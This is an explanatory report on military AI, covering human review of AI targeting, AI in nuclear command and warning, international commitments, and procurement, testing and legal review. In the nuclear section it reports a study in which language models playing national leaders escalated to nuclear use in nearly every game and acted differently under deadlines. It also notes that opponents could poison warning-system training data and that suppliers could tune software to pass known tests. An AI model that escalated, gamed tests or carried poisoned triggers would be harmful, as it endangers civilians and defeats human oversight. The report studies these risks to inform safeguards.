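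When software proposes targets faster, the number of wrong strikes can grow faster than the number of proposals. Suppose 5 of the 100 proposals an hour are wrong and the officer catches 3, so 2 wrong strikes go ahead. The software then speeds up to 200 proposals an hour with the same accuracy, so 10 are wrong, and the officer has 18 seconds to review each proposal. If the officer now catches only 4 of the 10, 6 wrong strikes go ahead, three times as many as before, from twice as many proposals. These figures are invented, but wrong strikes will grow faster than proposals whenever reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as they get less time.

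Better software reduces the problem. At 99 per cent accuracy, only one of the 100 proposals would be wrong. But an officer who sees so few mistakes might stop looking carefully. A headquarters can test for this by secretly adding false targets to the list, with safeguards to stop anyone from attacking them, and measuring how many the reviewers reject.

### Speed, accuracy, accountability and dignity

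The new targeting doctrine justifies more autonomy mainly by the need for speed. In a large drone raid, nobody has time to approve every shot, and a force that waits for approval may lose to a faster one. This argument is convincing for air defence, and the directive already exempts supervised air defence from the senior review. It is much weaker for attacks on buildings, because they stay in place while a person reviews the strike. Mobile missile launchers fall in between, because a launcher may leave within minutes but may also be parked beside an apartment block. Supporters of human approval can accept automatic defence against incoming missiles and still insist that a person decide on each strike against a building.

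Accuracy is a better argument for autonomy in the long run. Software does not panic, seek revenge or get tired, and it can examine more evidence than any officer. If it made fewer mistakes than people, requiring a human to decide could lead to more civilian deaths. Opponents reply that one flaw in the software can cause the same wrong strike in every unit that uses it, and that an enemy will try to fool it. Both are reasons to test the software, though, and one update can correct a flaw in every unit at once.

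A lower error rate may also fail to reduce the number of wrong strikes. Suppose officers choose 10 targets an hour and get 3 per cent wrong, while software chooses 100 an hour and gets 1 per cent wrong. The officers cause 0.3 wrong strikes an hour and the software causes one. If the war had a fixed list of 1,000 targets, the software would cause 10 wrong strikes instead of 30. So the benefit depends on whether commanders use faster targeting to finish the same list sooner or to strike more targets.

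Some critics worry that nobody will be held accountable for a machine's mistake. Courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent or something close to it. A programmer who wrote part of the software years earlier and a commander who trusted the Pentagon's tests may both be innocent. The US directive, the doctrine and the June memorandum all state in some form that commanders remain responsible. That is reasonable up to a point, because armies already hold commanders responsible for weapons that malfunction. But responsibility means little if the commander could not have foreseen the attack. Shinghal, the Indian general who wants the law to require human control, worried instead about a commander who could have questioned the software's advice and uses the software as an excuse.

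A human approver does not automatically solve this. If a junior officer has 36 seconds to approve a target, the officer may take the blame for a decision largely determined by the software and the headquarters' schedule. It would be fairer to also hold the person who set the pace responsible. To do that, investigators would need the kind of records the Senate committee proposed.

According to the argument from dignity, it would be wrong to let software kill an enemy soldier even if the software never hit a civilian. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a person should not die because of a decision by a machine, which cannot understand what it means to take a life.

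Sceptics reply that victims of war rarely receive that kind of consideration. An artillery crew usually does not see the people it kills, and a soldier who fires in hatred shows them no respect. Sceptics also ask whether a family would prefer to lose someone to a human mistake that a machine would not have made. Defenders of dignity can answer that the artillery crew, unlike the software, at least knows it is killing people and can refuse.

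The dignity argument applies only to weapons that kill people, so people who accept it can still allow a good deal of automation. A government could permit supervised weapons against missiles, drones and mines, and require a person to approve each attack on people or on places where people are likely to be. Crewed tanks and aircraft would be the difficult cases, since a weapon that recognises only the machine will kill whoever is inside.

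## What may AI do in nuclear command?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, links, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and order a nuclear launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed, in some form, the principle that people must control nuclear weapons or the decision to use them. Most of these endorsements concern the final decision, which depends heavily on what happens before it. India's ministry asked its 2018 task force about nuclear uses of AI but has disclosed none of the advice, so most of the public evidence comes from the United States and the United Nations.

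### Six steps from warning to launch

The nuclear command process has six steps: warning, assessment, advice to the leader, decision, authentication and launch. A hypothetical false alarm shows how an error can pass through all of them.

Missile warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track whatever is flying. AI could help distinguish a launch from a wildfire or sunlight on a cloud, but it could also mistake sunlight for three missiles.

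Officers then assess whether the missiles are real and where they will land. Software could combine the satellite and radar data, as air defence systems do, and add intelligence about the opponent's recent behaviour. If it has learned that attacks are more likely during a crisis, it may assign a higher probability that the three missiles are real when there is a crisis.

Advisers then give the leader a summary and a list of possible responses. AI could estimate casualties, rank the responses or write the summary. By this stage, the summary may describe the patch of sunlight in a single line, as "three missiles, high confidence". If the software omits "wait for the radars" from the list, the leader may not think of it.

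The decision comes fourth. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and nobody else has to agree. In this example, the president decides freely but relies on false information.

Crews must then authenticate the order, which in the United States means comparing codes in the message with codes they received in advance. AI could look for signs of tampering, but an attacker could also use it to imitate a leader's voice. Authentication would not catch the false alarm, because it proves who sent the order without testing whether the reason for it was true.

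People turn keys to launch a nuclear missile, then software guides it, and nobody can call it back. This stage could also become more autonomous. Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia has been developing, would have to cross an ocean largely on its own.

It is hard to tell how much of this AI already does. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, notes that nuclear-armed states have consistently been reluctant to disclose details of NC3. The best-documented plan is a strategy the Pentagon published in 2022 to connect the sensors and headquarters of all its services, with AI to organise and analyse the incoming information. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into this network. That does not prove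 that AI already handles nuclear warnings, but an error in a conventional system could reach the nuclear one more easily once the two are connected.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, eventually counting five. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused a false satellite reading. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. He thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing.

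*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that if Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders could have ordered immediate retaliation. No one can know whether they would have, because officers above him might have doubted the warning too. But his case shows what a person in the loop needs to be useful. He had a second source of evidence and an idea of what an attack should look like, and he did not fully trust the system, which was new. An officer whose software had been right for ten years might have been less sceptical.

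A modern classifier would probably recognise sunlight on clouds, since engineers could train it on recordings of that. The next fault is likely to be one nobody has recorded. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack either, so engineers have to train and test warning software largely on simulations. RSIS warns that software may perform well in simulations and still perform poorly in real operations.

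The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, that assessed the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing fears. Its output contributed to a scare later in 1983, when Soviet forces raised the readiness of their nuclear weapons in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN mostly repeated the officials' own assumptions, and that kind of error is harder to catch than the satellite error in Petrov's case because the people checking the output already believe it.

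Petrov could compare the satellite with the radars because the two worked separately. AI that combines them could weaken this protection even if it made fewer mistakes. Suppose that the satellites produce a convincing false alarm on one day in 1,000, and so do the radars. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day once in a million days:

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 days ≈ 2,700 years

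Now suppose one AI program interprets the data from both sensors and produces a convincing false alarm on one day in 100,000. It is a hundred times as reliable as either sensor, but it will raise a false alarm about once every 270 years, ten times as often as the two separate sensors both gave one on the same day. A state that adds AI to its warning system should therefore keep at least one source that doesn't pass through the same software.

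### Perimeter

During the Cold War the Soviet Union also built a semi-automatic system for retaliation, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked once somebody had switched it on:

1. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground shocks and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would cause.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a working link to the Soviet leadership.
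3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate after losing its leaders. It may have had a calming effect, because a leader who feared a surprise attack could switch it on and wait instead of launching on an uncertain warning. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

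A person made the final decision in Perimeter, so the system would arguably have met a rule that only a human may decide to launch. But the officer in the bunker would have known little beyond what the system reported, and could not have telephoned Moscow to check. If an earthquake had damaged the communication lines and the sensors had registered the shock as a nuclear explosion, the officer would have had no reason to hesitate of the kind Petrov had.

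### What a rule about the final decision leaves open

The obvious gaps in such a rule are warning and advice, but AI can also affect nuclear weapons through targeting. Military staffs prepare nuclear war plans years in advance, matching warheads to targets. If AI chose the targets or estimated how many civilians would die, its errors could remain in a plan until a president picked that plan from a short list.

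Searching for an opponent's nuclear weapons is separate from deciding to launch. States hide missiles on submarines and mobile lorries so that some will survive any attack and an attacker can expect retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could make these weapons much easier to find. That would make a preventive strike more feasible, and every nuclear power would have to assume that it might lose its arsenal.

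Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers. If an attacker can find and destroy each one with a probability of 90 per cent, ten will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is tiny:

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 38,000

If better tracking raises the probability to 99 per cent, one launcher will survive on average. The chance that none does is then:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

The calculation assumes that the attacker's errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if one decoy fooled all the software. An attacker would also have to be reckless to accept a 63 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation. The more realistic danger is that the owner of the launchers, out of fear, could launch on the first warning or let junior officers launch if they lose contact with the capital. A person would still make the decision, but with less time and worse information.

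Militaries can adopt AI for conventional war that could also help find nuclear launchers. In May 2025 India's army used software to predict where Pakistani gun and missile units would be. Nothing suggests the army was looking for nuclear weapons, but Pakistan has nuclear missiles on mobile launchers, and its planners can't rule out that the same method could find them. Submarines are harder to track, but a navy wouldn't need to find every one to alarm an opponent that keeps only one or two at sea.

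### What governments have promised

The American promise began as a suggestion that Chris McGuire made in 2021, while he was working at the White House. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast transcript, he recalls that defence officials found the idea strange and asked, "Why would anyone do that?" He says it got into the Nuclear Posture Review partly because they had bigger things to argue about.

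In that review, published in October 2022, the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. Britain had already promised in June to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, and in August the United States, Britain and France jointly made a similar commitment. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these texts.

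The word "informing" means that the American promise to keep a person in the loop also covers warning and advice. The promise still allows AI in both, and its supporters never meant to exclude it. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because he expects AI to greatly improve early warning. But an officer who has 30 seconds to read an alert and pass it on is also in the loop, so the promise doesn't guarantee that the person taking part can find a mistake.

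In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". The Arms Control Association treats this as reaffirming the earlier policy. But the new wording leaves out "all actions critical to", and someone could read it as requiring only one person somewhere in the process.

The November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi is narrower. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out warning, advice and targeting. Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement. He counts it as a success that both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, because China rarely commits itself on nuclear policy. Neither government explained how the other could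 check that it was keeping humans in control.

Other nuclear-armed states have used looser language. Russia told a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in 2026 that human judgment plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In October Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told a UN committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

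These governments also have no common view of what they have promised. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds no shared understanding of terms such as "human control" and "human in the loop".

### The United Nations vote

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December 2025 as Resolution 80/23. In it, the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over all NC3 systems, including those that use AI. The demand therefore covers warning sensors as well as the launch order. The Assembly also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". But the resolution is not legally binding and does not define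 control or oversight.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine votes against came from the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. India, China and Pakistan abstained.

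RSIS summarises the reasons most of them gave. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution ignored the possible benefits of AI for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan said the resolution missed risks outside NC3 and overlooked differences in how states manage their systems and what they disclose.

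Britain and France voted against a resolution that cites their own promises with approval. The objection about benefits has some basis, because the preamble describes the dangers of AI in detail and mentions its benefits only for disarmament. But the resolution's demands would not have stopped them from using AI in early warning under human oversight, which they say they intend to do. They may have been more worried about letting other states judge whether they keep their promises.

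In early December 2026, 75 countries meeting to review the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for full human control of those weapons, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### The Shenzhen declaration

In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin signed a joint declaration on peace that does not mention AI. Infobae's *El texto completo de la "Declaración sobre la paz"* (2026) reproduces the text, whose four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) lists AI among the important subjects the leaders left out.

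Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Trump separately said that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The dialogue could take up AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A three-way version of the Biden–Xi sentence would be an easy start, since Russia has already said something close to it. But Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

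### What American law covers

Section 1638 of the defence law for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* adds that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter how crews validate commands. Few other commitments deal with authentication. This one is weaker than it sounds because Congress titled the section a "sense of Congress", a form it normally uses for opinions, and wrote "should not" rather than the "shall not" used in a ban.

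The section is written to leave the earlier steps open to AI. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the section, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

The defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would go further and prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, would also forbid the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). The committee's bill does not include the ban on targeting.

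The committee's clause would change almost nothing at the Pentagon, since no American official proposes to let AI decide on a launch. Gillibrand's ban would change more, because it could keep AI out of the war plans described earlier, which a president has no time to check during an attack. It could also forbid useful software, such as a program that warns planners when a target is close to a hospital. A narrower rule might let AI flag problems with a target but not select one.

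| Commitment | Legal force | Warning and advice | Targeting | Decision and launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statement, 2022 (restated 2026) | Government policy | AI allowed, with a person in the loop | Not mentioned | Person in the loop |
| Biden–Xi, November 2024 | Shared statement | Not covered | Not covered | Human control of the decision |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Statement of policy in law | AI allowed | Not covered | Human action to carry out the president's decision |
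| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Not binding | Human control and oversight | Covered only within NC3 | AI must not start a decision on use |
| Senate committee's nuclear clause, 2026 | Draft law | Not covered | Not covered | AI banned from the decision |
| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | Draft law | Not among the announced bans | AI banned | AI banned |

None of the six covers the use of AI to track another country's submarines or launchers.

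### Three language models in 21 crises

A language model that gave advice during a crisis would be used long before the final decision. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behaved when they played the leaders themselves. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

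The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included accidents, which sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than intended without the opponent knowing it was an accident.

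In 95 per cent of the games in Payne's paper, or 20 of the 21, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising the alert level of their forces, in the same share of games. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices.

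In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. A nuclear warning leaves only minutes to decide, so a model that seems restrained in tests without a deadline may give quite different advice when used in NC3.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, but the rules probably encouraged this. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Some scenarios also included a statement that the model's opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games, so the results can't show that the models were more aggressive than humans would have been. Payne points to earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than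 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

The games also can't show what a model would advise a real president, because these models gave orders rather than advice and faced no consequences. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and newer models have since replaced all three. The results are a good reason to test any advisory model under time pressure, but they don't support a reliable estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

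### Threats that a computer would carry out

A government might automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. Threats of nuclear war against another nuclear power are hard to make convincing, because carrying them out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer similarly gives up the ability to back down.

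Survey experiments tested the idea on 800 British citizens in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Everyone read about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. The warning was vague in one version. In another he threatened to use a nuclear weapon, and in a third he made the same threat but announced that an AI system would carry it out automatically.

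In the first experiment, people who read about the automatic system put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, than those who read that Putin would decide. Among those who read about the automatic system, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 11 per cent in the other group. For the second experiment, the researchers removed the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automatic threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy Russia.

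The members of parliament reacted differently. They put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer was in charge, but their support for crossing the red line was about 9 percentage points lower when the computer was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimate because nobody could bargain with the computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

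There is some evidence that automatic threats work, but it is modest, and it is weakest for the respondents closest to power. A survey cannot show how a cabinet would act while Russian troops were crossing a border. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real government would suspect a bluff. The experiments do not test whether such a system would be safe, and Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend building one. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it can't have built the system mainly to make its threats more believable.

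### The case for some automation

Speed is the most common argument for AI in nuclear warning. Suppose a state needs eight minutes to detect and assess an attack, and seven to send an order and launch. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves the leader 15 minutes to decide. If AI halves the time for detection and assessment, the leader has 19 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes. Without AI, the state would be three minutes too slow to launch before the missile landed, while with AI the leader would have one minute to decide.

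Four extra minutes are valuable if the leader gets them. But the state could instead use them to delay the warning until it is more certain, or an opponent could cancel the gain by deploying faster missiles. One minute leaves time for little more than approving what the software recommends. A state with submarines that can survive an attack has a better option, because its leader can wait to see whether the missiles are real and retaliate afterwards.

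The argument for a system like Perimeter is that it assures retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who wrote in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response based on AI because new weapons leave so little time to react. The usual reply is that American submarines already make retaliation close to certain. This reply would weaken if AI made submarines easier to find, which is another reason to worry about tracking. An automatic system also gives hackers a target. In one scenario from war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack.

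AI could also catch human mistakes. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Software that compared the screens with the raw sensor data might have shown within seconds that no sensor had detected anything. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also describes benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, where people have time to correct an error. These uses are much easier to defend than automatic launch.

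The safest role for AI in warning may be as a second opinion that can cast doubt on an alarm but never raise one. If it wrongly confirms a false alarm, the officers are in roughly the same position as without it, provided they keep checking for themselves. It could do more harm by wrongly dismissing a real attack. RSIS warns that an opponent could poison the training data so that software ignores specific threats, and the tampering might stay hidden until a crisis. An opponent who believed this had worked might be more willing to strike first. A state that used AI this way would still need officers who could read the sensors without it.

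## What checks stand between a task force's advice and a weapon in use?

Suppose a task force recommends that an army's drones recognise vehicles automatically. The minister accepts the advice, and the army orders software like the vehicle detector described earlier, which labels each vehicle a drone films as military or civilian. An operator reads the label and decides whether to attack. Before the first strike, several groups can stop the software or send it back. Their checks are listed below in a typical order, although countries differ and the steps often overlap.

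| Step | Who can stop it | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Military planners | The need, and ways to meet it without AI |
| Purchase | Procurement officials | Bids, suppliers' claims and the draft contract |
| Data | Project engineers | Where the pictures came from and who labelled them |
| Testing | Testers, by reporting a failure | Scores and field trials |
| Legal review | Military lawyers, by advising against use | The intended use and the test results |
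| Approval | A senior officer or minister | A summary of the earlier steps |
| Training | The unit's commander | Crews' results in exercises |
| Monitoring | Commanders and the official in charge of the software | Recordings and reports of errors |

Most of these people depend on evidence that someone else chose to collect. If the planners never mention ambulances, the supplier may collect few pictures of them, and the testers will have no ambulance score to report. The lawyers and the general who approves the software will then read only that it is right 95 per cent of the time. All eight checks can miss the same fault because the pictures that would reveal it are missing.

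### Requirement and purchase

Many governments have endorsed principles for military AI such as reliability and accountability, but words like "reliable" are too vague for suppliers to build to or testers to measure. In the SIPRI report *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that ministries should turn the principles into error rates, confidence thresholds and testing rules before they invite bids. For the drone software, the army might demand that it label no more than one ambulance in 1,000 as military, including at dusk and in snow. If the army added that demand later, it could have to pay to collect new pictures and retrain the software.

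Planners should also ask whether the army needs AI for the job. Talking to suppliers early can help them find out, but Goussac and Boulanin warn that companies may shape the requirement around what they already sell.

The contract is the army's best chance to secure the evidence it will need for later steps. It can give the army the right to inspect the training data, receive the documents its lawyers need and test every update before crews use it. If the contract leaves these rights out, the supplier can withhold the information as a trade secret. A subscription makes the evidence even harder to get, because the supplier keeps changing the software and the army never has a finished product to test.

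Fast purchasing can leave out contract terms on testing and monitoring without anyone deciding to drop them. Ukrainian units can choose from more than 1,000 products in an online market run by the state programme Brave1. Each product reportedly passes a legal and ethical review first, but few details of the review are public. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for standard contract terms on independent testing and performance monitoring. A year later, the Pentagon launched its Replicator initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using agreements that avoid the usual purchasing regulations. Goussac and Boulanin could not establish from public documents how officials applied the responsible AI rules on that schedule.

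Britain's 2024 procurement model limits equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three, and has no explicit provision for responsible AI. Officials may still be applying responsible-AI principles out of public view. There is no evidence yet that better contract terms reduce errors in the field, though it is hard to see how testers could find a fault in data they have no right to examine.

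### Why a good test score can mislead

Engineers can test an aircraft's wing at a few loads and work out how it will behave at the loads in between, but they cannot reliably do this with software that has learned from examples. The software will usually give the same picture the same label, but a drone never films exactly the same picture twice, and a small change in light or angle can change the label. Testers therefore have to rely on many trials, and the results are evidence only about conditions like those they tried.

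The score also depends on the mix of pictures. Suppose 90 per cent of the test pictures show desert and 10 per cent show snow, and the software is right 98 per cent of the time in desert and 70 per cent in snow:

(0.9 × 98) + (0.1 × 70) = 95.2 per cent

The software passes a 95 per cent accuracy requirement. If the army then uses it on a northern front in January, nearly a third of its labels will be wrong, even though the software hasn't changed and the test was reported honestly.

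Rare errors need very large tests. To be 95 per cent confident that the software mislabels fewer than one ambulance in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent pictures of ambulances without a single mistake. Software with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass by luck only about 5 per cent of the time:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Three thousand frames from one video of one ambulance would not count, because they are nearly the same picture.

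A software update can then make the test result out of date. Suppose the old version makes 500 errors on 10,000 pictures and the new one makes 400, so accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent. The old version misidentifies two of the 100 ambulances in the test set and the new one misidentifies 12, but the overall score doesn't show this because the software has improved on trucks. Testers need separate scores for the mistakes that matter most. They also need fresh pictures from time to time, since a supplier who knows the test can tune the software to pass it.

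A ministry also needs its own way to check suppliers' claims. In November 2025 Britain launched a pilot of the AI Model Arena, built with the British company Advai. It compares models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. This should make it easier to reject weak products early, but a benchmark cannot replace a trial with the actual drone, camera and crew.

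### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies while a state is studying, developing, buying or adopting the weapon, so the legal review should start long before delivery.

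The lawyers would ask whether crews using the drone software could still distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. They might approve it for open desert but advise against it in towns. They usually need the testers' figures to decide, and a weapon that passes legal review can still work badly.

India and the United States have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. The protocol does not define "new" or "weapon", so even in member states officials could argue that software is not a weapon if it only sends labels to a headquarters, or that it is not new if the army adds it to a drone that lawyers approved years ago. Goussac and Boulanin also point out that a single review is poorly suited to software that keeps changing, and suggest that contracts provide for repeated assessments.

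Lawyers cannot repeat the whole review after every minor correction. A workable rule would be to repeat it when an update changes what the software can select or where crews may use it, or when the error rate passes the limit the lawyers relied on. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons similarly requires senior officials to review a weapon again after a substantial change.

### Who answers for the decision

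The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, released in March 2026, requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" at every stage from research to decommissioning. When software moves from the purchasing staff to the army, the officers must document the handover. The outgoing officer must record and accept the software's risks and limits, and tell the next officer about them. If the tests included only 20 ambulances, an investigator should be able to find out which officers knew that.

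The same officer must also ensure that the form of human control, such as a person in the loop or on the loop, suits the system. This gives one official a lot of discretion, and the policy sets no error limits to guide it. Staff must seek legal advice on AI in weapons "at the earliest opportunity", including on whether an Article 36 review is necessary. Parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General provide outside oversight, but they will usually learn of a problem after the software is in service.

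The UK Ministry of Defence has a more detailed directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It covers requirements, data, testing, modification and suppliers, and separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. The ministry says in the cover note that the directive is in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the tools for meeting it are still being developed. Teams that cannot yet meet it have to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

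Seventeen British defence organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers make sure their organisation has suitable processes, and submit a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors can check. They are not responsible for testing systems, certifying them or putting them into operation, so the Army's nominee would not normally decide whether the drone software was ready. The people running the project, who have the most to lose from a delay, would manage most of its risks and report the serious ones upwards. Novel, high-risk or contentious uses may need approval from very senior officials or ministers.

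The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the officers' first public report, describes the work as at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. All the officers' statements mentioned the shortage of qualified people, which the report calls the most significant challenge. They also said that contract terms urgently need to be more consistent, a concern Goussac and Boulanin share.

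The ministry concludes in the report that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. That is hard to reconcile with a shortage in every organisation, and the report does not give the number of projects reviewed, delayed or stopped. Officials had expected the problem and told the ministry's outside advisers that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets had to cover skills and technical checks, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). Britain's RAID taskforce, with its exemptions from standard controls, will add to the demand for the same few experts.

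General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir Kamat, the head of DRDO, launched India's Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework on 17 October 2024, according to IndiaAI, a government website. Its criteria depend on the level of risk and cover five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. DRDO has since produced separate guidelines for developers on verifying and validating AI, its director general Chandrika Kaushik said in Business Standard's *DRDO DG Chandrika Kaushik stresses need for indigenous AI in defence sector*.

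Kaushik also said that DRDO was adding AI to almost every system it develops where there are data to analyse. So the organisation that builds much of India's military AI also helped write the standards for judging it. DRDO has the expertise, but someone outside it should be able to reject its products. Public accounts of ETAI do not identify anyone with that role, or any product that has failed. Australia's arrangement makes it easiest to find the responsible person, while Britain has published the most about how its arrangement works in practice.

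### After the weapon reaches its crews

A commander can keep the drone software out of use until crews are ready. Exercises should include wrong labels so that crews practise rejecting them. Crews also need to know where the software did poorly in testing. An operator who knows about its poor results in snow can take longer to examine snow-covered ground.

Some faults will appear only in service, and a single unit may not recognise them. Suppose 50 units each use the software to label 200 vehicles a month, and it mislabels an ambulance as a military truck once in every 1,000 labels. Each unit will see this error about once every five months, and its crew may dismiss it as a fluke. Only someone with every unit's reports can see that it happens about ten times a month across the army.

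Both chambers of the US Congress have considered ways to collect such reports. The defence bill that the House passed on 22 July 2026 would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development to operation, according to MeriTalk. The Senate committee's bill would set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. Near misses are especially valuable because they can expose a fault before anyone dies, as when an operator rejects a wrong label. If Congress finishes the bill, it would do better to combine the Senate's collection of near misses with the House's requirement to fix faults than to adopt either proposal alone.

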